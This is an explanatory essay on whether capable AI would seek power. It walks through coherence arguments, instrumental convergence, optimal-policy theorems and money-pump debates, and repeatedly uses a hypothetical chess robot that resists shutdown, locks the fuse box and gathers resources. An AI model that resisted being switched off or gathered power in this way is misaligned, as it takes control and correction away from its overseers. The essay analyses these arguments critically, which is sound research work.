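# Coherence Arguments and Optimal-Policy Theorems as Grounds for Expecting AI to Seek Power

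## Two ways to argue that capable AI would seek power

In the study of AI risk, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to shape what happens, such as staying in operation, acquiring money or computing hardware, or stopping people from changing its goals. Many researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power by default, even if nobody designs them to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. If these researchers are right, an agent with a harmless-looking goal could still resist correction and compete with people for resources.

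Two arguments with a common origin support the expectation that capable AI would seek power. The coherence argument is that a capable agent does not throw away things it values, and so must act as if it were maximizing some numerical measure of how good outcomes are. The optimal-policy argument starts from mathematical models of an agent moving through an environment, where the best plan for most goals provably keeps options open.

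### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. (The paper went online in November 2007 but is usually dated to its publication in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008.) He claimed that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off.

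The reasoning has two stages, which are clearest in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture Omohundro gave on the paper in March 2008. The first stage is about rationality and needs two terms from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more desirable outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Suppose the robot's utility function counts the games it plays today. If it recharges before starting, it will certainly play six games. If it starts at once, it has a 70% chance of playing eight games and a 30% chance that the battery dies after one. Starting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, which is less than 6, so a robot that maximizes expected utility recharges first.

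To explain why a machine would choose like that, Omohundro appealed to a theorem from the foundations of microeconomics. As he summarized it, an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

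Omohundro thought that market competitors and natural selection push agents out of such habits, but only those that some rival is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would go further, looking for every possible vulnerability in itself and fixing those it could without using too many resources. The limit of this process is an agent that maximizes expected utility.

This reasoning leads quickly to power-seeking. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen, and the robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued similarly that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow better outcomes, so an expected utility maximizer will develop subgoals of getting them.

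The link between the stages is weak in two places. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong assessing Omohundro's paper, points out that a theorem about what happens to agents that fail to maximize expected utility does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. And the self-protection step hardly seems to need the theorem. A chess-playing robot with slightly inconsistent preferences between checkers and Go would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not play chess while off.

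### Bostrom's thesis and the two claims inside it

The best-known later statement of the idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, does not use the theorem. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, based the thesis on intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is one an agent has for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it has because it helps with something else. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

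Bostrom granted that a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, but he denied that this gives agents any strong general reason to repair such beliefs. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, would lose little by keeping its beliefs as they are, and it would save some mental effort. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

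The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sums up Bostrom's position as humility about a superintelligence's ends without the same humility about its means. The position is attractive because it would let us predict the behavior of agents whose goals nobody knows. But the thesis infers one claim from another, and Thorstad (2026) separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.

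Goal Realization is about what would help an agent achieve its goals. It is easy to grant for the chess robot, since a second computer would help it play better and a lock on the fuse box would help it play longer. Goal Pursuit is about what the robot would actually do. Thorstad argues that agents usually have more than one goal and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Money would help him with many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a robot that gave some weight to its owner's wishes might see that locking the fuse box would mean more chess and still leave it unlocked.

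Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from AI needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, namely that agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Even hoping for a monthly salary is a pursuit of power of a sort. Bostrom gave a reason to think that modest goals might still lead an agent to acquire vast resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but an expected utility maximizer keeps checking as long as no other action offers it more. This argument for unlimited resource acquisition assumes strict maximization, which Bostrom's argument for self-preservation did not need.

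### States, policies and rewards

The optimal-policy argument uses concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical scores. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

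The chess robot starts in a hallway. It can either press its own off switch, which turns it off permanently, or go to the chess table. From the chess table it can stay or move to the checkers table, and it can switch tables any number of times, one move per time step. It cannot return to the hallway. This is a small but complete MDP. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, such as "go to the chess table and stay there". A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives at every time step it spends in that state.

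Rewards that come later may count for less. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a factor between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks with each further step, so that a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about 0.1% as much when γ is 0.5. An optimal policy makes the total discounted reward as large as possible on average.

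Suppose nobody knows the robot's reward function, only that it assigns the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to "off", "chess" and "checkers" in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give "off" the 3. With γ = 0.9, switching off is optimal in those two orders and staying on is optimal in the other four, because staying on leads to two places where the highest reward might be and switching off leads to only one.

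### The two arguments, premise by premise

The steps of the coherence argument through C3 follow a reconstruction by the philosopher Adam Bales. His paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* credits Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as the inspiration. The last two steps are Omohundro's.

C1. If an agent does not maximize expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades (a money pump) that guarantees it loses something it values.

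C2. Sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to be exploitable in this way, because exploitability gets in the way of acting competently.

C3. So sufficiently capable agents are likely to act as if they maximize expected utility for some utility function.

C4. For most utility functions, survival and resources allow the agent to reach a higher expected utility.

C5. So sufficiently capable agents are likely to try to survive and to gain resources.

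The most discussed version of the optimal-policy argument rests on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The outline below follows Thorstad's restatement.

O1. An MDP can represent the agent's situation, in which some actions keep many later states reachable and others, such as shutting down, make them unreachable.

O2. Nobody knows in advance which reward function the agent will have, so we should consider every function that results from rearranging the same reward values among the states.

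O3. If one action keeps open every option that another does and more (up to a relabelling of states), it is optimal for at least as many of these reward functions as the other.

O4. Sufficiently capable agents will follow policies that are optimal, or close to it, for whatever reward function they have.

O5. So sufficiently capable agents are likely to keep their options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown.

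O3 is a simplified statement of a proven result. Turner and colleagues also proposed POWER, a measure of how well placed an agent is across many reward functions. They went beyond O5 to claim that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in the environment. Thorstad stresses that they offered this claim as a conjecture, with little argument.

The two arguments have different strengths. C4 and O3 both play the role of Goal Realization, but C4 is an observation about what achieving goals usually requires, whereas O3 is a theorem about a particular class of models. C3 and O4 both help get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit by describing an agent that does whatever best serves its goal. The coherence argument gives reasons to expect such agents, in C1 and C2, while the optimal-policy argument assumes them. Neither argument can necessarily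 borrow from the other, because a utility function over outcomes is different from a reward function over states.

### Goals, horizons and abilities

How much we can predict about a given AI system from either argument depends on the argument's assumptions about the content of the agent's goals, how far ahead the agent looks, and how capable it is.

C3 assumes nothing about the content of an agent's goals. As Tarsney notes, expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes (he also doubts that the threat of sure losses shows agents will be maximizers in the first place). A robot that ranks being switched off above everything else is consistent, and it will try to get switched off. So nothing about power follows from C3 alone, and the coherence argument needs C4 as a claim about which utility functions are likely. The optimal-policy argument uses the spread in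 O2 for this purpose, but it also restricts the form of goals. Tarsney points out that the theorems in this literature assume a discounted sum of rewards that separate across time, meaning that what one step contributes does not depend on the steps before it. A robot's goal of never repeating an opening doesn't fit this form unless each state also records every game so far.

How far ahead an agent's goals extend matters just as much. Bostrom derived self-preservation only for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". C1 to C3 don't guarantee such a goal, since a robot that cares only about its next move can have consistent preferences. In the optimal-policy argument, γ sets the horizon. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.4 in the hallway example changes the count from four against two to three against three. The result changes when checkers is worth 3, "off" 2 and chess 1, because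 the short-sighted robot no longer finds it worthwhile to pass through the chess table to reach checkers.

Both arguments assume an agent with ideal abilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the utility-maximizing picture, because updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the space of possible futures grows exponentially. Omohundro already concedes part of this for C2 by saying that an AI would remove its irrationalities only if the repair took few enough resources. O4 requires more, because the agent must find an optimal or near-optimal policy. No one has worked out optimal play even for chess, which has fixed rules and 64 squares, and the robot's problem is more complex because it includes the building, the fuse box and the owner.

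## From avoiding sure losses to having a utility function

C1, the first premise of the coherence argument, connects losing money in a series of trades with failing to maximize expected utility. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains the connection with pizza toppings. Suppose an agent prefers mushroom to pepperoni, anchovy to mushroom, and pepperoni to anchovy, and will pay $1 for each upgrade. It starts with a pepperoni pizza and $100. It pays $1 to swap pepperoni for mushroom, $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Now it has a pepperoni pizza again, but only $97. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will repeat the trades, and after 33 rounds it has a pepperoni pizza and $1.

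No utility function over toppings fits these preferences. Mushroom would need a higher utility than pepperoni, anchovy a higher utility than mushroom, and pepperoni a higher utility than anchovy, so pepperoni would need a higher utility than itself. To avoid the cycle, an agent has to rank the toppings and pay only for swaps to a higher-ranked one. A topping's rank can then serve as its utility.

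### Money as a measuring stick

The agent wanted each of the three swaps, so it isn't obvious that it has lost anything. Wentworth answers that money works as a measuring stick of utility because more of it is better, all else equal, and because amounts of it add. Pepperoni with $97 is therefore worse than pepperoni with $100, and three fees that each seemed worth paying add up to a loss of $3. So an agent that makes these trades either has no utility function over toppings or doesn't prefer more money given the same pizza. An agent of the second kind, which might enjoy handing over dollar bills, has lost nothing by its own standards.

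We can't say that an agent is exploited until we specify what it wants more of. Without this restriction, we can find a utility function that fits any behavior, such as one that ranks entire histories of pizza swaps. The resource can be energy or time instead of money, and then the agent can lose it without a trading partner. For example, a robot with cyclic preferences about standing near apples, bananas and carrots could drain its battery walking between them. Wentworth thinks that how to recognize this "measuring stick" is an open problem in unfamiliar systems, where we don't already think of something as a resource.

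### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An order of toppings is still much less than expected utility maximization, which also requires weighing outcomes against their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when an agent's preferences have this structure. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem uses four axioms:

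- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. This forbids leaving a pair unranked.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. This forbids the pizza cycle. It also forbids being indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, and between two and three, while preferring three to one.
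- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (otherwise Z), for any third lottery Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. This forbids preferences that change when the same chance of something else enters both options.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. This forbids treating Z as so bad that no gain from Y to X could justify even the tiniest risk of it.

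By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

Σ P_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) · u(o)

Here the sums run over the possible outcomes o, and P_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X.

To see where the numbers come from, say we have an agent that ranks anchovy first, mushroom second and pepperoni last. We assign anchovy a utility of 1 and pepperoni a utility of 0. If the axioms hold, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting mushroom for sure and a gamble that yields anchovy with that probability and pepperoni otherwise. If that probability is 60%, mushroom has a utility of 0.6. The agent must then prefer mushroom to a coin flip between anchovy and pepperoni, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

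This is a representation theorem, which gives the conditions under which a certain mathematical description fits an agent's preferences. It contains no money, trades or losses. It implies that the agent in the pizza cycle has no utility function over toppings, but not that the agent will lose $3. To get C1, we have to show separately that an agent violating any one of the axioms is open to a sure loss.

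### Pumps for an agent that looks ahead

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims to have money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something that is "almost" a money pump against agents that violate continuity.

He finds the ordinary money pump against cyclic preferences unconvincing. An agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational, so a convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance. The pizza pump doesn't work on such an agent, because it can see that if it holds anchovy it will pay to return to pepperoni. Swapping mushroom for anchovy would therefore leave it with pepperoni and $97, which it likes less than mushroom and $99. So it pays $1 for the mushroom pizza, an upgrade it wanted, and refuses the next trade.

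Gustafsson gets around this by putting the payment first. The agent holds pepperoni, and the exploiter offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer to swap the pepperoni for anchovy at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, for mushroom at no charge. The agent reasons backward from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers mushroom to pepperoni. The middle offer would therefore be a choice between anchovy and mushroom, and it would take anchovy. So its first choice is between pepperoni less $1 and anchovy. If it prefers pepperoni to anchovy by more than a dollar's worth, it pays the dollar to keep a pizza it could have kept for free.

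The pump for independence works in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But it prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since either could leave it with nothing. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed into both options.

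Now suppose the agent has a ticket with a 1/3 chance of $3 million, drawn in two stages. The ticket survives the first stage with probability 2/3, and a surviving ticket has a 1/2 chance of winning. The exploiter announces that he will offer a sure $1 million for the ticket if it survives the first stage. The agent knows it would accept, so keeping the ticket now amounts to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which it likes less than a 1/3 chance of $3 million. It will therefore pay, say, $100 for the exploiter to withdraw the offer. It then has the ticket it started with, less $100, when it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both to pay the $100 and to sell for $1 million.

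The argument for continuity is weaker because an agent that violates continuity gets something for its money. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any risk of sudden death for the extra bar. According to Bales, such an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the worst outcome, and would also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. The price stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards zero, but the benefit never reaches zero, so the loss is never guaranteed.

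All of this assumes that at each step the agent considers only what it can still get, not what it turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. An agent with cyclic preferences could escape the payment-first pump by sticking to a resolution to keep the pepperoni, but it would have to refuse mushroom at the last offer even though it preferred mushroom. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the time.

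His conclusions are also about what rationality requires, and he says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. C1 can rest on merely possible trades, but a prediction about what AI systems will do depends on how likely those trades are.

### Options that an agent leaves unranked

The axiom most open to doubt is completeness, which requires that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, so the axiom is not trivial, even though an agent offered two pizzas has to do something. If the agent is indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, adding a dollar to either will make it prefer that one. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. For example, someone choosing between two very different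 careers may still have no preference when one of them offers a slightly higher salary.

Suppose an agent has such a gap between anchovy and mushroom, and a dollar or two either way doesn't close it. It holds anchovy. It might swap the anchovy for mushroom and then swap the mushroom for anchovy less $1, since neither swap goes against its preferences. It has then lost a dollar. But it might equally well stop at mushroom, and Gustafsson accepts that a scheme the victim can walk out of at any point is not much of a scheme. So he adds a rule of caution, under which an agent avoids any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. With the rule, he can force the loss. The exploiter makes up to four offers, and acceptance of any of them ends the business:

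1. Pay $1 and keep the anchovy.
2. Pay $2 and keep the anchovy.
3. Swap the anchovy for mushroom at no charge.
4. Swap the anchovy for mushroom and pay $1.

At the fourth offer the agent has no preference, so it might accept or refuse. That makes refusing the third offer risky, because the agent could end up with mushroom less $1 when it could have had mushroom for free, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to mushroom. So it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between anchovy less $2 and mushroom. It again has no preference, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with anchovy less $2, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to anchovy less $1. So the cautious agent pays $1 at the start.

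The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks a sensible agent wouldn't behave like this. In 2023 he proposed a rule for agents with incomplete preferences: never choose an option you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. An agent following this rule won't pay $1 for mushroom at the fourth offer, because it refused free mushroom at the third. It also won't pay $2 at the second offer, because it refused to pay $1 at the first. An agent that refuses the first offer therefore ends up with anchovy or mushroom for free, and the pump fails.

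Thornley also argues that following the rule never means acting against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can reason backward. Suppose the agent gave up X for a choice between Y and Z. It would have done so only if at least one of them was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule excludes Y, which goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and the agent would not have given up X.

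Gustafsson discusses a close variant of the rule, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He concedes that the money pump for completeness would fail if rationality required following this variant. He replies that rationality doesn't require it, because the free mushroom is gone by the fourth offer and ignoring it isn't irrational. That may be right, but it doesn't help C1 very much. To predict what a capable AI would do, we need to know whether it would follow the rule, and it has a good reason to, because following the rule protects its money without giving up anything it prefers.

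Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and for the version of independence that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires both assume it. The pumps against strict cycles and against the lottery ticket's owner don't need that assumption.

### The argument over "coherence theorems"

Thornley presented his rule as part of a broader attack on the appeals to "coherence theorems" that writers on AI risk often made. They meant theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is one that some available alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found none that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Leonard Savage's theorem are both representation theorems, though Savage's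 also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, which shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

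In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter called the title "straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems are real and do apply to agents that are coherent in a certain sense. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition from earlier writers and did not dispute that some theorems are relevant to coherence, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology. The same commenter also found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacks it. Another reader suggested two: a system that imitates human values, including their gaps, and a system that defaults to doing nothing when it recognizes a situation unlike its training. Both seem possible, but neither is an existing powerful system that someone has examined for gaps.

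Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem on the spot. He used the standard money pump to argue for transitivity. For completeness, he argued that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them in whichever direction the pump requires. He said that adding these arguments to the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the first pump rules out only cycles of strict preference, while transitivity requires more, and that his rule defeats the second. Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock is best described as indifferent between everything, which is compatible with completeness, whereas his agent could be arbitrarily powerful and strictly prefer some things to others.

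Another exchange in the comments did more damage to Thornley's position, I think it is fair to say by his own account.

A reader imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might pick C. It would then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A minus two pennies when it could have had A for free. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees the later offers will choose A. But he also said he had become less convinced that advanced AI would know its trades in advance, and that the pump seems to work without this assumption. His rule helps little here. Once the agent has turned down A, the rule forbids it to choose B, so it has to keep C even though it prefers B.

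Wentworth later rejected incomplete preferences on different grounds. He had described an agent that keeps anchovy if it has anchovy and keeps mushroom if it has mushroom, and had said that it was not necessarily exploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?* he retracted this and argued that such an agent can do better, by its original preferences, if it commits in advance to more complete ones.

We can see how this might work by thinking of the agent as a committee of two members, each with a veto. The committee will get one of two equally likely offers. One would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the same with the members swapped. Whichever offer comes, the member who would lose vetoes it, so the committee gains nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. A committee bound by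 this agreement acts as if it were maximizing the sum of its members' utilities, which ranks all the options.

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" that rejects any trade some member ranks below what the agent already has. He agreed that agents using this rule pursue dominated strategies. But the committee could instead look at the whole problem at the start, plan to accept either offer, and keep to the plan. It would get the same gain without ranking every other pair of options it might face.

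The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A commenter on Thornley's original post conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and then followed it. Thornley thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. If the conjecture is right, such an agent can look like an expected utility maximizer within any one decision problem. But it may not have a single utility function that carries over from one problem to the next, and if its preferences have many gaps, its behavior over time could be quite different from a maximizer's.

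### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

Bales's objections would hold even if Thornley were wrong about completeness. He accepts that there are exploitability arguments for three of the axioms, but there is none for continuity, so he concludes that an agent could avoid every sure loss and still not maximize expected utility. He also doesn't think advanced AI would necessarily satisfy continuity for other reasons. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. This wouldn't make the AI easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether giving the money to the stranger, who may well be lying, was the best use of it.

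One repair is to use a mathematical model of preference that drops continuity, and some of these models drop completeness too. But they constrain an agent less, so they may also be less useful for predicting what it will do. Bales is more sympathetic to keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that it is an assumption.

He also rejects C2, the premise that sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to be exploitable. Developers and market competition will push AI systems to become more competent, but he doubts that this will make their preferences fully consistent. Company boards are under heavy competitive pressure too, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. These preferences form the same cycle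 as the pizza agent's, yet boards like this run successful companies. Bales doesn't claim that this is strong evidence, but it does suggest that cyclic preferences can do an agent little harm.

Inconsistent preferences may do an agent little harm, because a money pump requires an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has the right goods to trade. Anyone that determined could also lie to the agent or threaten it, and perfectly consistent preferences would not protect it. Making an AI more consistent also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at, say, reasoning about financial markets, and full consistency requires a great deal of computation.

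Removing an inconsistency also has a drawback when an AI improves its own successor, the case Omohundro relied on. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor without the cycle, which prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, an outcome the first AI considers worse because it prefers C to A. So an inconsistent AI may have a reason to keep the inconsistency, and self-improvement doesn't automatically remove it.

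Bales's case is strongest for losses that require an exploiter, but weaker for losses like that of Omohundro's driver, who wastes fuel going in circles between three cities without anybody's help. An AI that did this in its ordinary work would be a worse product, and developers would notice and train it out. Bales allows for this with a weaker version of C2, in which pressure towards competence pushes AI systems closer to being unexploitable, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that buys supplies every day would probably have consistent preferences about prices, but it might still have cyclic preferences among options that nobody ever offers it.

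### What the coherence argument delivers

C3, the claim that sufficiently capable agents are likely to act as if they maximize expected utility, does not follow from the threat of sure losses, but a more limited result does. It applies to an agent that wants more of some resource whose amounts add, knows which offers are coming, and always acts on its preferences among the options still open to it. If such an agent never knowingly gives up any of the resource for something it could have kept for free, whatever it is offered, then it has no cycles of strict preference. It also never reverses a strict preference between two options when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.

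Getting from avoiding sure losses to having a utility function also requires assuming completeness, continuity, and some principles about when one gamble is better than another. An agent that meets all these conditions maximizes expected utility for some utility function. For actual AI systems, the argument supports only a tendency toward maximizing expected utility, strongest where inconsistency would make them lose something they regularly need.

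## What a coherent agent may want, and over what period

We can't infer what an agent wants from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a set of outcomes but doesn't restrict what they are. They could be pizza toppings, states of the world on some future date, or histories, which are complete records of what the agent observes and does. If they are histories, any behavior maximizes some utility function.

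### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this point with a robot that only twitches. A random number generator drives its motors, and no part of it plans anything. But a utility function can assign 1 to the history the robot actually produces and 0 to every other history. No behavior could get more than 1, so the robot perfectly maximizes this function.

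If chance events could lead to many different histories, the same trick works one step at a time. After any history h, an action a is worth

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less at some step. (There is a catch if the robot can break down, since it might earn more overall by skipping a twitch that would wreck it. We can fix this by paying nothing more once the robot has departed from its policy.)

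A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its battery, and perhaps to hoard spare parts. Shah's robot has no such reason, because if it breaks down tomorrow, the breakdown is part of the history that has utility 1.

An agent that cares about histories may also appear to be money-pumped when it is getting what it wants. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The traveler ends up where she started with less money, but she got the few days in Paris that she wanted. Wentworth's measuring stick rules out this explanation, but only by adding an assumption about what the agent wants.

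Shah concludes that coherence alone does not imply any risk from AI. An argument for risk also needs an assumption about the structure of the world or about which utility functions AI systems will have. He tests this by imagining a deterministic universe in which an AI can predict exactly what will happen. The AI would presumably be no less dangerous there, but it would never face a lottery, so the axioms would require little more than that its preferences be transitive. It would be odd if transitivity were what made AI dangerous.

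Shah does think people are likely to build AI systems with goals. But his reasons are about what people want from AI, and he denies that a theorem about consistent preferences can replace those reasons.

### Grace's pressure toward consistency

Grace, who wrote her reply for the research group AI Impacts, agrees that coherence rules out no behavior. But she objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, and a forecast has to be about what is likely. A coherent agent could twitch on the floor forever, but that doesn't mean agents under pressure to become coherent are likely to end up doing so.

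She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. Suppose an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things, or likes prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But suppose it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these two inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even if an observer can explain its purchases as coherent.

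In Grace's view, coherence constrains combinations of behavior and internal states. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple is more likely to drive off eventually.

The pressure to become coherent could come from the agent itself, its makers, or competition with more consistent agents. Grace guesses that a reformed agent will usually resemble the original agent, with less internal conflict. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on about twelve, rather than come to want a particular sequence of balls or something unrelated. It will also push harder for whatever it wanted, because it no longer wastes effort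 working against itself, as a company does when it cycles through three chief executives with different plans.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, which involves pairs of gambles much like those of the lottery ticket's owner. She also concedes in a footnote that an incoherent agent may have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent, which is close to Bales's point about an AI that builds a successor. Some odd preferences are consistent and so face no internal pressure to change. For example, an agent might value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its owner may still want to fix it after refusing to pay $13 for a red ball and then finding that the agent paid $15 because it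 was Tuesday.

Shah replied in the comments on Grace's post that he had been arguing against the inference that a superintelligent agent must care about things because it is rational. He thinks her argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that these things are fairly simple. In 2021 he wasn't sure that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, cared about anything, and he thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system might not.

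Grace then proposed two senses of having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something, at least some of the time, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Grace and Shah agreed that coherence gives an agent that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them, and that it may have no effect on an agent with no goals. Shah regards the step from being intelligent to weakly having goals as a relatively weak point in the case for AI risk. Grace wrote up the dispute in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah said the write-up looked good to him.

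The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Grace's argument needs preferences that exist inside the agent, apart from its behavior, but she defines them as a tendency to produce certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is itself behavior. He compares expected utility to the health points of a video game character. We could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be badly confused. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that it would be a big advance to prove that doctors doing triage should act as if everyone had health points, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepted that such a proof might help with triage, but not with designing livers.

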